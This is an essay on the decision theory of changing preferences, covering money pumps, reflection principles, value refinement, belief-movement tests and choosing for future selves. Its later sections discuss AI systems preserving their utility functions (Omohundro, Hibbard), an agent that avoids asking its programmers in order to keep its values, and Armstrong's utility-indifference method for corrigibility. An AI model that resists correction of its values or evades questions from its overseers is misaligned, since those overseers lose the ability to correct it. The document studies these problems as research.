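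Thornley's main example is an agent with incomplete preferences. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent between the egg and the album, they would prefer the egg with the dollar. Suppose they start with the egg and a dollar, swap these for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. They have lost a dollar, though neither swap went against their preferences. To an observer, their preference might seem to have changed and then changed back.

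This agent can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If it had given up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone. Thornley shows that an agent can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference if its preferences are transitive and it foresees its trades.

Gustafsson would object that once the agent has the album, it can no longer get the egg with the dollar, so taking the egg alone is not irrational. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that an advanced system would take the egg alone. Thornley is asking what such systems will do, and they would have good reason to adopt the policy.

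A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that by this reasoning there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, since those also rest on assumptions one can reject. Thornley answered that earlier writers had defined coherence theorems by a specific conclusion, and that none of the results they cited reaches that conclusion. Another critic tried to prove such a theorem by having a trader swap incomparable goods in whichever direction completes a cycle, but an agent that follows Thornley's policy would refuse the last swap. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the general claim more precisely and proves it false. Thornley is therefore right about the theorems, although an agent without a protective policy can still lose money.

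The policy is less helpful when preferences change. Suppose the farmer buys a grain voucher on Monday without expecting to change their mind. On Tuesday, they can keep the grain voucher or pay $1 to get the water voucher back. By Tuesday's preferences, both results are worse than the free water voucher they gave up on Monday, so the policy forbids both. Thornley's proof that the policy always leaves an agent at least one permitted option depends on the agent's preferences staying the same.

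### A reversal with reasons and one without

The trader who sells vouchers only needs to meet the farmer before and after the farmer's preference reverses, whether the farmer came to love water over a year of drought or overnight. A single reversal is enough for a sure loss, though a farmer who goes back and forth will lose more, at $1 a swap. Exploitation therefore shows that an agent's earlier and later preferences conflict and that the agent lost money in handling the conflict, but it doesn't show which preferences, if any, are at fault.

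A farmer whose tastes change still differs from one who learns something. Suppose a water voucher is worth $10 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, while a grain voucher is always worth $5. On Monday, a farmer with a water voucher thinks there is a 30% chance of a dry year. The voucher is therefore worth $3 on average, and the farmer pays $1 to swap it for grain. They expect a forecast on Tuesday, which has a 25% chance of raising the probability of a dry year to 90% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 10%. If the probability rises, the water voucher will be worth $9 on average, and the farmer will pay $1 to get it back.

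This farmer may also end up with the original voucher and $2 less. But on Monday they are glad to have the option to swap back. It has a one in four chance of bringing them a net gain of $3, so it is worth 75 cents to them. The farmer whose tastes are about to change would pay up to $2 on Monday to have the same option taken away. The farmer waiting for the forecast also cannot know on Monday that it will favour water, because then they would already want the water voucher.

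## Whether an agent may expect its own values to shift

A reflection principle requires an agent's present attitude to equal the average of the attitudes it expects to hold later, weighted by their chances. A farmer waiting for a forecast meets this requirement when a water voucher may be worth $9 or $1 to them on Tuesday and they value it on Monday at the weighted average, $3. A farmer who prefers grain on Monday but knows they will prefer water on Tuesday does not meet it. If the principle applies to values, an agent that can foresee which way its values will drift already violates it and has something to correct.

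### Reflection for beliefs

Philosophers first stated the principle for beliefs. Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, illustrates it with a weather forecaster who gives a forecast every evening and updates it the next morning. Suppose the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, although their own procedures would lead to a morning forecast below 20% whatever data came in overnight. We can tell that something is wrong with the evening forecast without waiting for the weather. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to hold.

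For exact probabilities, van Fraassen derives a stricter condition. Let P be someone's present probabilities and Pₜ their probabilities at a later time. Then for any claim A:

P(A | Pₜ(A) = x) = x

In words, on the supposition that they will later give rain a probability of x, they should give it a probability of x now. This conditional form implies the average form, in which the present probability equals the average of the possible later ones. The converse does not hold, which matters below.

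Both forms allow an agent to think that a change in one direction is likely. The farmer with the water voucher thinks there is a 75% chance that its value will fall by $2 and a 25% chance that it will rise by $6, so the farmer's expected change is zero.

The obvious counterexamples involve drink and drugs. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, describes someone who is sure that they can't drive safely after ten drinks, and that after ten drinks they would think they could. Under the conditional form, they should trust the drunken opinion. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, lists other kinds of cases, including forgetting. If you are eating spaghetti tonight, you may know that in a year you will think there is only a 10% chance that you ate it tonight, but that is no reason to doubt that you are eating it now.

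Van Fraassen has two replies. One is that states such as a drunken stupor may not contain genuine opinions, so the principle doesn't apply to them. The other appeals to integrity. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, and that their own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. The scientist should resolve to change their mind only for good reasons, rather than simply predict that they will become a materialist, as they might predict that their hair will turn grey.

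Maher answers that someone who violates reflection is declining to endorse now a commitment they may make later, not admitting that they will break one. Similarly, you might say that you would be foolish to marry a certain person even if you came to want to. This seems right, since resolving to think well does not guarantee success. Briggs therefore requires reflection only of people who are certain that they will update by Bayes's rule on true evidence. Others should correct for the error they expect. If you expect your future certainties to be 5% too high, you should now give a claim a probability of 95% on the supposition that you will become certain of it.

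### Reflection for desires

Van Fraassen also applies reflection to exchange rates between goods. A boy, Pierino, values one block at three marbles today and knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. His present rate lies outside the range of rates he expects to have, just as the forecaster's 50% lay outside the range of possible morning forecasts. A trader could exploit Pierino in the same way as the farmer with the vouchers, but van Fraassen no longer bases his argument on such losses.

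In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes, as a principle for desires in general, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. As Schwarz states it in *Desire Reflection*, an option's present desirability must equal the average of the desirabilities the agent expects it to have later.

The principle applies only when the option is the same at both times. A farmer who knows that the reservoir will run low knows that they will soon give up more grain for a megalitre of water. This doesn't violate the principle, because they already value an extra megalitre more in a shortage than in a time of plenty. They would violate it if they now preferred to receive grain in September but knew that by August, without learning anything new, they would prefer to receive water in September.

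Schwarz shows that the average form can fail even for someone who only learns. Mary can buy a $1 ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, an administrative error still gives her a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. She sensibly plans to buy. Later, she will find out whether she won, but will have forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Either way, she will hope she didn't buy one, because she would then be $1 richer. Not buying is worth about 10 cents to her now, but she expects to value it later at $1,000 if she won and nothing if she lost, which is about $500 on average.

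The conditional form holds in this case. If Mary doesn't buy a ticket and will later value not buying at $1,000, she must have won without a ticket, and she already values that at $1,000. The average form fails because it uses the overall chance of winning, about one half, while the present value of not buying depends on the chance of winning without a ticket. The two forms agree when what the agent will learn is independent of whether it takes the option.

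Mary's trouble also depends on her treating acts as good or bad news, as evidential decision theory does. If she instead valued acts by what they cause, then on learning that she had won, she would think she probably won because she had a ticket, and she would be glad to have bought it. Arntzenius likewise argues that evidential decision theory, unlike standard causal decision theory, violates the average form.

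Schwarz also shows that if people change their desires only in rational response to evidence, the conditional form for beliefs implies the conditional form for desires. It is less clear why desires should obey such a principle when something other than evidence changes them. One possible reason is the desire-as-belief thesis, which holds that a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe or expect it to be good. A foreseen change in desire would then be a foreseen change in belief about what is good.

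Many philosophers think David Lewis showed this thesis to be inconsistent with Bayesian decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that Lewis relied on a condition that conflicts with the version of the theory he assumed. But the paper also refutes every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness. Anyone who rejects the thesis altogether needs another reason to treat later desires as better informed than present ones.

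### Foreseeing a shift and choosing one

Maher suggests that to regard a shift in your probabilities as learning is to satisfy the conditional form of reflection with respect to it. The cause of the shift doesn't matter. If a drug would make you certain how a coin will land, you wouldn't normally call this learning. But if you thought a friendly genie would make the coin match your new belief, you would expect that belief to be true, and you could learn the result by taking the drug.

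So we can't rescue reflection by limiting it to learning, because the limited principle would be impossible to violate. We can still use it to test whether a change in values counts as learning. If an agent foresees its values drifting in one direction on average, independently of what it will choose, it can't also describe the drift as learning about what is valuable. The change might still have another justification. For example, someone who values independence may expect to respect conformity more after a few years in the police. If they think those years will teach them that conformity is valuable, they should respect it more already. Otherwise, they should expect the job to change them without teaching them this.

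According to Maher, it is not irrational to foresee a shift that violates reflection, but it is often irrational to cause one. Suppose you can bet on a fair coin, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. Your best choice is not to bet. A free drug would make you certain of heads or certain of tails, with equal probability and independently of how the coin lands. That certainty would lead you to bet. Before taking the drug, you can foresee that you would win only half the time, so taking it has an expected cost of 50 cents.

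Maher proves that, under certain assumptions, an act that may cause a shift that violates reflection has no higher expected utility than one after which every shift would satisfy reflection. He assumes that the acts matter only through their effect on later choices, and that anything you would learn from the first you would also learn from the second. He also assumes that neither act influences the facts you will later bet on or gives you evidence about events it doesn't cause.

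When the conditions fail, it can be rational to choose a violating shift. If a god gave eternal bliss to everyone who was certain that pigs can fly, it would make sense to take a pill that produced this certainty. Maher's other exception involves Persi, a magician who will tell you how the coin will land. You think there is a 90% chance that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you would end up certain. Briggs points out that Persi would also be right half the time when guessing, so he has a 95% chance of being right. Your expected gain from listening to him and then betting is therefore 85 cents. Listening will make you too confident, but it is your only way to get the information.

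The same reasoning extends to values if an agent judges its later choices by its present values. A farmer who hates dust has a reason to avoid anything that would make them love it, because they would then make choices they now consider bad. Millgram's car salesman falls under the exception for rewards, because liking the useless extras helps him sell them.

### Thinking an option through

People also change their valuations by thinking more carefully about what they already care about. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and each want it. At first, they think they can only fight over it or divide it. After some thought, they realise that there are different ways to divide it. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about.

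London and Mohseni call this value refinement. The agent splits an option A into two versions that it had not previously distinguished, with utilities u₁ and u₂. If q is the probability that the agent would carry out A in the first way, the utility of A after refinement is U₁(A) = qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂. Their refinement reflection principle requires the present utility of A to equal the expected value of this average:

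U₀(A) = E[U₁(A)]

For example, suppose heavy irrigation is worth 10 to a farmer and sparing irrigation is worth 9. The farmer then thinks about when to irrigate. Heavy irrigation turns out to be worth 14 at night but only 6 at midday, when much of the water evaporates. If the farmer would otherwise have been equally likely to irrigate at either time, heavy irrigation is still worth 10 on average. But the farmer can now choose to irrigate at night, so their best option is worth 14, which is 4 more than before.

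The farmer doesn't need to know beforehand which version will turn out better. If they think there is a 50% chance that the versions are worth 14 and 6, in one order or the other, and a 50% chance that both are worth 10, the expected gain from thinking about which is better is 2.

London and Mohseni prove that refining an option into two versions has a positive expected gain under certain assumptions. The option must be one of the best the agent currently has, and the agent must satisfy their reflection principle. The agent must also think that the versions might differ in value, and give each some chance of being the one it would have carried out without refinement. Refinement must cost nothing, and the agent must be able to choose between the versions afterwards. The proof relies on the fact that the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater if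 they differ and both have positive weight. When refinement has a cost and brings less each time, the agent should continue only while the expected gain from the next round covers its cost. If successive rounds would bring gains of 4, 2 and 1 and each costs 1.5, the agent should stop after two.

Refining the options can also remove the need to decide how much weight each aim gets. Suppose a farmer scores heavy irrigation 8 for crop and 2 for water, and sparing irrigation 4 and 6. Which is better depends on the weights. The farmer then divides heavy irrigation into drip irrigation, which scores 9 and 7, and flooding the field, which scores 7 and −3. The averages for heavy irrigation are still 8 and 2, but drip irrigation scores highest on both crop and water, so it is the best option whatever the weights. London and Mohseni prove that this has some chance of happening as long as the agent's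 uncertainty allows for such an option. An agent that seems to need new weights may therefore only need a more detailed list of options.

The theorem assumes the reflection principle and depends heavily on it. If the farmer expected that further thought would leave heavy irrigation worth 8 on average, the principle would require them to value it at 8 already and to prefer sparing irrigation. The principle doesn't settle whether 8 or 10 is the better estimate. The agent also needs probabilities for how it will value distinctions it hasn't yet drawn, which is demanding for someone who has never thought about when to irrigate. And because the principle has the average form, it can fail in cases like Mary's, where what the agent will discover is correlated with the option it takes.

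London and Mohseni also restrict refinement to cases where an agent specifies more precisely what it is already committed to. They exclude changes that transform its preferences, as some life-changing experiences do. Their result therefore applies to the farmer who discovers night irrigation, but not to the one who comes to love water for its own sake. Bradley's rule can determine what follows from that farmer's new love of water, but not whether the farmer should have expected it.

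Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have proposed similar principles for agents that become aware of new possibilities. As London and Mohseni report, one requires an agent's probabilities to equal the average of those it expects to have after its awareness grows, and the other requires a rational agent not to expect its preference ranking to change.

The second principle is plausible only if "expect" refers to an average. Suppose the farmer values heavy irrigation at 10 and sparing irrigation at 9, and believes that further thought has a 25% chance of raising the value of heavy irrigation to 16 and a 75% chance of lowering it to 8. The average is still 10, so the farmer satisfies the reflection principle but will probably end up preferring sparing irrigation. A rule against thinking that a reversal is likely would also prohibit many ordinary cases of learning, such as waiting for a forecast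 that will probably be unfavorable.

### Measuring the movement

If an agent changes its mind because it is learning, the changes should follow a pattern that an observer can check without knowing the agent's evidence. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is highest at one half and zero at certainty, and measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

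For example, suppose someone watches two fair coins land one after the other and tracks the probability that both land heads. It starts at 1/4, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to one or zero, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

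Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. In a large betting market on sports events, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid price changes.

The test can miss predictable drift. When a probability changes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − p′). A Bayesian expects p′ to equal p on average, so the expected difference is zero. But if p is one half, the difference is zero whatever p′ is, so someone who always moves from 50% to 75% passes the test even though the change is predictable.

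Weights, unlike probabilities, have no fixed range. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for estimates of a quantity that can take any value, expected movement equals the expected fall in variance, so the observer also has to know how uncertain the agent is at each stage. Without knowing this, the observer has no grounds to suspect any series of estimates, because any series could be common for some learner.

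The test therefore applies to a weight only if the weight is an estimate of something and the agent's uncertainty about it is known. Suppose a farmer thinks that, after full consideration, they would value a megalitre of water at either 0.5 or 2 tonnes of grain, with equal probability. They now value it at 1.25 tonnes, with a variance of 0.5625. If they settle the question, their rate moves up or down by 0.75, and the square of that movement equals the variance, as the test requires. If their rate instead rises to 1.7 and returns to 1.25, and does this five times, the squared movements total 2.025, although the farmer is as uncertain as at the start. This could happen once by chance, but it would not happen regularly to someone who was learning. If the farmer is certain of their rate every day, their variance is already zero, so any change fails the test.

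Apparent drift also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a megalitre of water is worth 2 tonnes of grain to the agent today and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4 tonnes next year. The average is 2.5 tonnes, so water seems to be gaining value. But a tonne of grain is worth 0.5 megalitres today and will be worth either 1 or 0.25 megalitres next year, an average of 0.625, so grain seems to be gaining value too. To test for drift, the observer has to measure in a good whose own value to the agent is not in doubt.

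### A medical test and a forgotten train

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn argues that the usual models leave out something an agent needs when it expects its preferences to change. These models describe the agent's options, probabilities and utilities at each stage, and how likely each stage is to follow. Spohn tells two stories that he believes fit the same model but call for opposite choices.

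In the first story, you have a 50% chance of having a disease. The treatment works well if you have it and is unpleasant if you don't. In the second, your train leaves at either 8 or 11, with equal chances, and you can go to the station early or late. The payoffs are the same in both:

| | Disease, or train at 8 | No disease, or train at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the treatment, or go early | 2 | −2 |
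| Refuse the treatment, or go late | −10 | 2 |

If the chances are even, taking the treatment has an expected payoff of 0 and refusing it has an expected payoff of −4, so taking it is the better choice. Similarly, it is better to go to the station early.

You can now do something that may change your beliefs. In the medical story, you can have a test that costs almost nothing. It has a 25% chance of making you certain that you have the disease, a 25% chance of making you certain that you don't, and a 50% chance of telling you nothing. In the train story, you can go to bed without writing down the two times. There is a 50% chance that you will remember both in the morning. Otherwise, you will forget one of them, with an equal chance of either, and be certain of the other.

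Spohn thinks it is obvious that you should have the test and that you should write down the times, and the expected payoffs support this. Refusing the change is worth 0 in both stories. If your new certainty is always correct, you get a payoff of 2 whichever train you become certain of, and you become certain half the time, so allowing the change is worth 1. If your new certainty is independent of the truth, being certain of the 8 o'clock train makes you go to the station early, with an expected payoff of 0, and being certain of the 11 o'clock train makes you go late, with an expected payoff of −4. Each has a 25% chance, so allowing the change is worth −1.

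The average form of reflection doesn't distinguish the two stories. In both, your later probability has a 25% chance of being 1, a 25% chance of being 0 and a 50% chance of being 1/2, so the average is 1/2. The movement test doesn't distinguish them either, because in both stories the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are 1/8. Briggs notes that the average pattern can hold by "lucky evidential coincidence", when someone expects to make mistakes but has no idea in which direction.

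However, Spohn also specifies how your later beliefs relate to the truth, and these figures don't fit the story about forgetting:

| Later belief and truth | Spohn's probability | Random forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of 8, train at 8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Certain of 8, train at 11 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Certain of 11, train at 11 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Certain of 11, train at 8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Unsure, train at 8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
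| Unsure, train at 11 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

On Spohn's figures, you would forget the train time only when you had it wrong. Forgetting would then be as useful as the medical test, and you shouldn't write anything down. His advice is sensible because you might miss the train, but that danger exists only on the figures for random forgetting. Those figures violate the conditional form of reflection, because the chance that the train leaves at 11, given that you will be certain of 11, is only one half. The two stories therefore refute models that include only the chances of each later belief, but a model that also includes how those beliefs relate to the truth can distinguish the stories.

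### Better and worse states to judge from

Spohn's other two stories are harder to judge because they involve preferences that don't depend on information. In one, you are looking at a beautiful travel brochure late in the evening and want to book a trip for €3,000. You can commit yourself to booking it first thing in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether you still want to go. In the other, you are about to walk down a street where hawkers sell ornate souvenirs that you don't want. You can ignore them, or listen and perhaps be talked into buying something.

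In both stories, your preferred option is worth 1 to you now and the alternative is worth 0. If you leave the matter open, there is a 50% chance that these values will swap. Spohn doesn't think either case has an objectively correct answer, but many people would sleep on the decision about the trip and ignore the hawkers.

He suggests that the missing parameter is whether you regard the later state as a better or worse one to judge from. If you trust your judgement in the morning more than your excitement tonight, then by reflection you should value booking and not booking at 0.5 each. Committing tonight is then worth 0.5, while waiting is worth 1, because in the morning you will choose whichever option you then prefer. If you don't trust the preferences you would have after listening to the hawkers, you keep your present values. Ignoring the hawkers is then worth 1 and listening to them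 is worth 0.5.

The probabilities separated the medical test from the forgotten train by comparing a later belief with a fact about the disease or the timetable. They can't separate these two stories, because the model contains no corresponding fact about whether the trip is worth wanting. Spohn accepts that a more detailed model might separate them, but he expects that someone could then construct a more sophisticated pair of stories.

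Spohn (2023) turns this idea into a rule for beliefs in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*. When you compare your present opinion with one you held earlier or will hold later, you should follow whichever you take to be superior. That is the later opinion if you learn something in between, and the earlier one if you forget something. For example, if you can't remember the date of a dental appointment but think you were sure yesterday that it was on Tuesday, you should now believe it is on Tuesday.

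Spohn argues that one of two different opinions always counts as superior, because beliefs are judged by a single standard, truth. He doesn't make the same claim about personal change in general. People can become better in some respects and worse in others, and they often have no settled preference between the people they might become. In those cases, a rule of following the superior state gives them no guidance.

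## Which preferences should judge the change

In many of life's biggest decisions, such as becoming a parent or moving to a new country, neither a person's earlier preferences nor their later ones are clearly better to judge by. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul have both written about such choices. Ullmann-Margalit called them "big decisions", and Paul calls the experiences they lead to "transformative" because they change some of a person's core values. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child can't decide just by asking what they prefer, because their preference may change once they adopt.

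People deciding whether to change their preferences could judge the change by their present preferences, the ones they would have afterwards, or a mixture of the two. Designers of artificial agents could also build an agent that is indifferent to whether its preferences change.

### Present preferences

Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U and could swap it for another function, V. If it keeps U, it will later choose whichever option has the highest U. If it swaps, it will choose by V instead, and can't end up with an option that has a higher U. The agent uses U to decide whether to swap, so swapping never looks better than keeping U, and it looks worse whenever V would lead to an option with a lower U.

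For example, the farmer assigned a utility of 100 to heavy irrigation and 85 to sparing irrigation before the drought. Suppose they could take a course that would teach them to love water for its own sake. They would then rate sparing irrigation at 130 and choose it. By their present utility function, that choice would be a loss of 15, so they should refuse the course. The 130 doesn't count because it comes from a utility function they don't yet have.

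The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would try to preserve their utility functions for this reason. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives a proof. At each step, Hibbard's agent chooses an action and the policy (a rule for making all such choices) that it will use from then on. It scores every policy by its present utility function. If switching to a new policy had a strictly higher expected score than keeping the current one, the new policy would have to do better after at least one possible observation. This is impossible, because the current policy already picks the highest-scoring action and successor policy after every observation.

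The general argument depends on several assumptions, some of which Hibbard states explicitly:

- The agent judges the swap by the function it has when it decides.
- It can predict how each function would affect its later choices.
- It discounts the future at a constant rate, so it doesn't already disagree with its later self about timing.
- The swap affects outcomes only through the agent's own later choices. In particular, nobody else can read or alter its program.
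- Keeping U costs no more than adopting V.
- U ranks outcomes without regard to which function the agent has.

An agent can accept this argument and still learn, just as the farmer who refuses to take the course can still listen to the forecast. Hibbard points out that an agent improves its predictions by looking back at what it has observed, not by asking which predictions would bring it the most utility.

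The argument gives us reason to expect that preferences will tend to last, but it doesn't show that an agent's current preferences are better than the ones it turns down. A farmer who already loves water would refuse a course that taught them to stop loving it, because they would then irrigate heavily and lose 30 by their current utility function. Each farmer is right to refuse by their own standard, so their refusals don't show which of them has the better preferences.

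### Changing preferences in order to satisfy them

An agent may have reason to swap U for V if one of these assumptions fails. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) lists three exceptions that Omohundro recognised. An agent may care about the form of its own utility function, need a lot of resources to store it, or want to influence other agents.

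The storage exception need not change the agent's choices. Suppose an agent wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has proved the conjecture, it can save memory by deleting the part of its utility function that applies if the conjecture is false.

Influencing others is a more serious exception. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI system that promises a person called Alice a reward for treating it well. Suppose her help is worth 10 to the system and giving the reward reduces that by 3. Once Alice has helped, the system does better by keeping the reward. She foresees this and doesn't help, so the system gets nothing. Now suppose the system adds a penalty of 5 for breaking promises to its utility function, and can prove to Alice that it has done so. Giving the reward leaves it with 7 and breaking the promise leaves it with 5, so it will give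 the reward. Alice therefore helps, and the system gets 7 by its original utility function instead of 0.

According to Miller and colleagues, three conditions account for most cases of this kind. The agent must expect the change to make it better off, judged by its old function; it must care how others treat it; and they must be able to observe its function at least partly. A good reputation can sometimes serve the same purpose as a new function. But others will trust the reputation of an agent that can rewrite itself less, because it has less to lose by cheating if it can win back trust later by changing its function. Miller and colleagues expect a system far more powerful than any other to keep its original function, while one with many equal competitors might give up almost all of its function to survive.

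Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, argues that people should change their preferences when doing so would better satisfy the ones they have now. Suppose you want as many of my marbles as possible, and I'm tired of guarding them. I offer you five if you come to want exactly five, since you would then have no reason to steal the rest. Otherwise you get none. You can therefore get more marbles only by giving up your preference for as many as possible. Macintosh treats deterrence similarly. Someone who loves life too much to retaliate can't deter an attacker, so they should come to prefer retaliating against anyone whom this preference would deter.

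Macintosh accepts that this can leave people frustrated. Suppose I will give you five marbles only if you come to hate marbles, and will then force them on you. Macintosh thinks you should still change, because five is better than none by the preference you have when you choose. One might object that nobody satisfies a preference by losing it. Macintosh replies that people can want something to happen without wanting to be there, still wanting it, when it does. For example, they buy life insurance so that their families will have money after they die, when they themselves will have no preferences.

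Judging a change by present preferences gives odd results when we try to separate coherent changes from arbitrary ones. If a trader offered the farmer 50 tonnes of grain to start loving dust, the change could easily pass. A love of water that the farmer developed after a year of drought would fail if it left them with less grain. The test measures how useful it is to have the new preference, and a preference for anything can be useful to have, as the car salesman's liking for extras is.

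### Making the agent indifferent

An agent that protects its present preferences makes them hard to correct. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that assigns a probability of one half to cakes being valuable and one half to deaths being valuable. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is valuable.

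If the agent judges every result by its present mixture of values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. It expects asking to lead to each result half the time, for an average of 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it instead judged each result by the values it would have after hearing the answer, asking would be worth 2, the average of 1 and 3, and it would ask.

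This helps only while the agent can't predict the answer. If it knows the programmers will say "cake", asking is worth 1, so the agent will again avoid the question. Armstrong therefore proposes a reflection principle for values, under which the agent's actions can't change the probability it expects, on average, to give each set of values.

As with Mary's lottery ticket, the average form isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. It knows that the programmers, if asked, will say the harder one is valuable. Asking leaves the average probability that cakes are valuable at one half. But if the agent asks, it will make one thing worth 1, when it could have made three worth 0.5 each. Armstrong concludes that the principle must also hold conditional on any fact, such as which option is harder. It isn't clear how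 to build an agent that meets this requirement.

Armstrong's more practical proposal makes an agent indifferent to a change of utility function by compensating it. Suppose the agent has function u and may receive a signal to switch to v. If it switches, it gets this new utility function:

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

The second term subtracts the utility the agent expects from v after switching. The third adds the utility it would have expected from u without the switch. To keep "no switch" always possible, Armstrong sends the signal through a random process with a tiny chance of permanently blocking it.

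Suppose an irrigation controller maximises the grain harvest and expects 100 tonnes. The farmer may switch it to a function that also counts stored water, under which its expected score would be 130. Without compensation, a controller that maximised its score under whichever function it had would try to bring about the switch. With compensation, its expected score after the switch is 130 − 130 + 100 = 100, the same as before, so it has no reason to encourage or prevent the switch. After the switch, the two added terms are constants that don't affect which option scores highest, so the controller maximises the new function. The method also needs no common scale for the two functions. If every value of the new function were ten times as large, the expected score would still be 1,300 − 1,300 + 100 = 100.

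The drawback of this indifference is that the agent in effect plans as if the switch will never happen. Before the switch, it ignores what it will value afterwards. The controller would empty the reservoir tonight for one more kilogram of grain, even if it knew that it would start to value water tomorrow. It can also fail to achieve its present goal. Suppose it could act now to add 5 tonnes to the harvest, or wait a month and add 8 tonnes. Armstrong proves that it will wait even if it knows that it will switch next week, after which it may no longer care enough about grain to act.

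Armstrong mentions other drawbacks. The agent has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and it might build other agents that lack one. It also accepts any change that arrives through the approved channel. The controller would start valuing dust as readily as it would start valuing water, so someone else has to decide which changes to send.

### Averaging over past, present and future selves

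Macintosh argues that nobody can rationally choose by both their present and their future preferences. Someone who now prefers films to a house, but will later prefer the house, would have to prefer each to the other. This is a good objection to following two opposed rankings in full, but it doesn't apply to a compromise between two utility functions, which produces a single new ranking.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes such a compromise. He treats a person as a group of selves who exist at different times, with the present self making decisions on the group's behalf. The utility of an outcome is a weighted average of the utilities that those selves give it:

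U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

The weights α₁ to αₙ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The person then maximises the expected value of U, using their present probabilities.

Pettigrew averages the utilities of a person's selves at different times, but not their beliefs. All the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if the present self uses its own beliefs, as long as these take account of all its evidence. The selves share no such aim for their utilities, so a future self could complain if the present self ignored what that future self will want.

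Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. Conservation work suits her values now. Police work doesn't, but she expects that after some years in the police she would come to value it highly. Each career gets its utilities from the selves she would have if she chose it:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
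| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Conservation work averages 6 whatever the weights. If Aneri's future self has a weight of w, police work averages 2(1 − w) + 18w, or 2 + 16w, which is more than 6 when w is more than one quarter. She should therefore choose conservation if w is 0.2, since police work then averages 5.2, and join the police if w is 0.3, since it then averages 6.8.

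The calculation requires a common scale for the utilities of different selves. If the 18 should have been 34, the threshold would fall from one quarter to one eighth. Pettigrew discusses several conventions for setting such a scale.

### Who sets the weights

The present self sets the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality rarely dictates what they should be. He instead offers considerations for setting them, such as gratitude. Blandine spent years practising music and studying so that she could support herself in a band, but has recently lost interest in music and wants to study physics. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's past selves made sacrifices that earned her a university place, so she may reasonably give their wishes some weight, as she might the wishes of a grandparent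 who had made sacrifices for her. Pettigrew's short article *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) compares what we owe our other selves to a moral duty.

Pettigrew also considers how closely the selves are connected. He draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit large estates. The nobleman signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can cancel. He expects to lose his ideals, so he makes her promise not to cancel it even if he asks her to. Years later, he asks. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because in an important sense the older man isn't the person to whom she made the promise. Pettigrew takes this to support giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values.

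This rule gives a future self less weight as its utilities become more extreme, so a fanatical future self cannot determine the choice just by caring intensely. But the rule also makes the present self the standard for weighting the others. Aneri's future self rates police work at 18, far above her present rating of 2, so the change that makes joining the police attractive also reduces the weight of the self who would enjoy it.

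In a review of Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance. Fernando can commit now to giving 10% of his pension to charity, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit, since he is closer to his present self than to his retired one. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable for her to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. The theory allows this, but it also allows the opposite, because its only strict requirement is that the weights add up to one.

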